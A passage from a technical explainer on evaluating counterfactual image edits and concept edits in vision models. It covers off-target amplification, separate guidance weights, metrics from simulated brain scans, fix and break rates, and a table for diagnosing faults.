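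The cause was a training step that pushed the edited image to match a list of yes-or-no labels. Suppose a patient has mild fluid around the lungs, and the classifier gives the real x-ray a disease probability of 0.65. When the system edits the patient's race, this step also pushes the disease probability towards 1. The fix was to use the classifier's probability for the real image, here 0.65, as the target for the attribute that should stay the same. Editing sex then raised disease AUC by only 0.3 points, down from 3.6.

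Amplification can also happen without that training step. Many image generators start from noise and use a "guidance weight" to control how strongly they follow a description of the desired picture. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) showed that when a single weight applies to every attribute, raising it to strengthen the edited one strengthens all the others too. In one mammogram, an edit to breast density added circular skin markers. Their method gives one weight to the edited attribute and the attributes it causally affects, and another to everything else.

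When the researchers edited sex in chest x-rays, the off-target change was 0.6 points with separate weights and 10.7 with a single weight. The earlier system scored 9.0 with yes-or-no targets and 5.7 with softer ones, so softer targets helped much less here than in their original test. On faces, adding a smile with separate weights lowered the AUC for "male" by 1.5 points, while a rival method raised it by 3.0. The researchers count this as an improvement. The change is smaller, but weakening an attribute is also collateral change. Their method also needs the causal graph in advance. If the graph is missing an arrow, the method will hold a real effect of the edit fixed, and the edit will still pass a test based on the same graph.

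Using a classifier as the judge has its own risks. Stanley, Vigneshwaran and colleagues, in *Synthetic Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Comprehensive Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, simulated brain scans of 2,002 people, each with and without a small deformation, so they knew exactly how each edited scan should look. If $z$ is the true change in the pixels and $\tilde z$ is the change that a system made, their two scores are

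$$E=\frac{\tilde z\cdot z}{\|z\|^2},\qquad A=\sqrt{\|\tilde z\|^2-(E\,\|z\|)^2}.$$

Effectiveness $E$ is the fraction of the true change that the system made, and amplification $A$ is the size of the part of the system's change that is perpendicular to the true change. With two pixels, a true change of $(4,0)$ and an actual change of $(3,2)$ give $E=0.75$ and $A=2$. The system missed a quarter of the true change and added an unwanted change of size 2. If $E$ is greater than 1, the excess is also collateral change, even though it is in the right direction.

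A classifier judged that one system had added the deformation in 98.0% of scans and another in 83.9%. But comparison with the true scans showed that the first system made the intended change less consistently than the second and altered more of the rest of the brain. This comparison is more informative than a classifier wherever simulated pairs exist, but these simulations contained only local deformations, so they don't show how either system would handle real disease.

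### Counting what an edit fixes and breaks

An average can also hide how many correct predictions an edit breaks. Shi and colleagues report an error-correction rate, the share of wrong predictions that become right, and a collateral-damage rate, the share of right predictions that become wrong. On ImageNet, their mildest edit corrected 41.08% of errors and broke 2.67% of correct predictions. On the bird photographs, it corrected 60.67% and broke 9.92%.

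The two rates have different denominators, which makes the damage look smaller than it is. About 76% of the bird predictions were right before the edit. The edit made 9.92% of those wrong, or 7.6% of all photographs, and corrected 60.67% of the errors, or 14.3% of all photographs. It therefore broke roughly one prediction for every two it fixed.

Stronger edits did more harm. When Shi and colleagues raised the concept scores by four times as much, ImageNet accuracy fell to 77.3%, below its level before any edit. The edit corrected 52.81% of errors but made 17.28% of correct predictions wrong. Replacing all the scores with 0-or-1 labels was worse, making almost half of the correct predictions wrong. They attribute this partly to concepts that their automatic labelling had missed, and partly to the loss of information about how strongly each concept was present.

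"Collateral damage" here means damage to the label, so an edit that made ten other concepts wrong would still count as harmless if the predicted class stayed the same. A developer who cares about propagation can instead calculate how often the edit fixes and how often it breaks predictions of the unedited concepts. If an update raises accuracy on those concepts by 5 points, it may have fixed 6% of predictions and broken 1%, or fixed 20% and broken 15%, and a doctor would trust the model much more in the first case.

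### From symptom to cause

Different faults can produce the same symptom, and a second edit often separates them. Suppose a hypothetical change to "lung cancer" raises the model's estimate for smoking. The tester can then edit smoking and check whether the estimate for cancer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably has the causal arrow between them backwards. If it does, the model is either conditioning or storing the two concepts in overlapping directions. Editing an unrelated concept, such as the coin toss, helps tell these apart, because conditioning on it leaves smoking and cancer unchanged, while overlapping directions may not.

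If an effect doesn't change after the edit, the graph may have no path to it from the edited concept. If there is a path, the tester can measure the causal concept effect along it. A value near zero suggests that the network computes the effect directly from the picture without using its cause. The tester can then blur the part of the picture that shows the effect and repeat the edit to see whether the connection works when the direct evidence is weak.

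If a correction is the wrong size, the tester should compare the updated probabilities with actual frequencies, both in data like the training set and in data from the new setting. If the probabilities are wrong in both, the update rule is probably at fault. If they are wrong only in the new setting, the base rates have changed.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Causes move under a hypothetical change | The model conditions on the edit, an arrow points the wrong way, or the concepts overlap in a hidden layer | Update only the edited concept's effects, correct the arrow, or set targets that hold the causes fixed |
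| A correction erases a rare combination, such as a yellow body with a dark crown | A learned correlation outweighs what the picture shows | Compute the covariance separately for each picture, lock values that the user has confirmed, and list every concept that changed |
| Two exclusive concepts are both true | The edit overwrote one entry, and the model has no rule linking it to the other | Edit the whole group together, or add the exclusion as a constraint separate from the causal arrows |
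| An effect stays unchanged | An arrow is missing, or the network reads the effect from the picture and barely uses the arrow | Add the arrow, or train on edited examples in which the picture gives poor evidence of the effect |
| An update has the wrong size | The base rates come from another population, or the rule moves the edited logit further than the user's report justifies | Re-estimate the base rates from local cases, or condition on the reported value itself |
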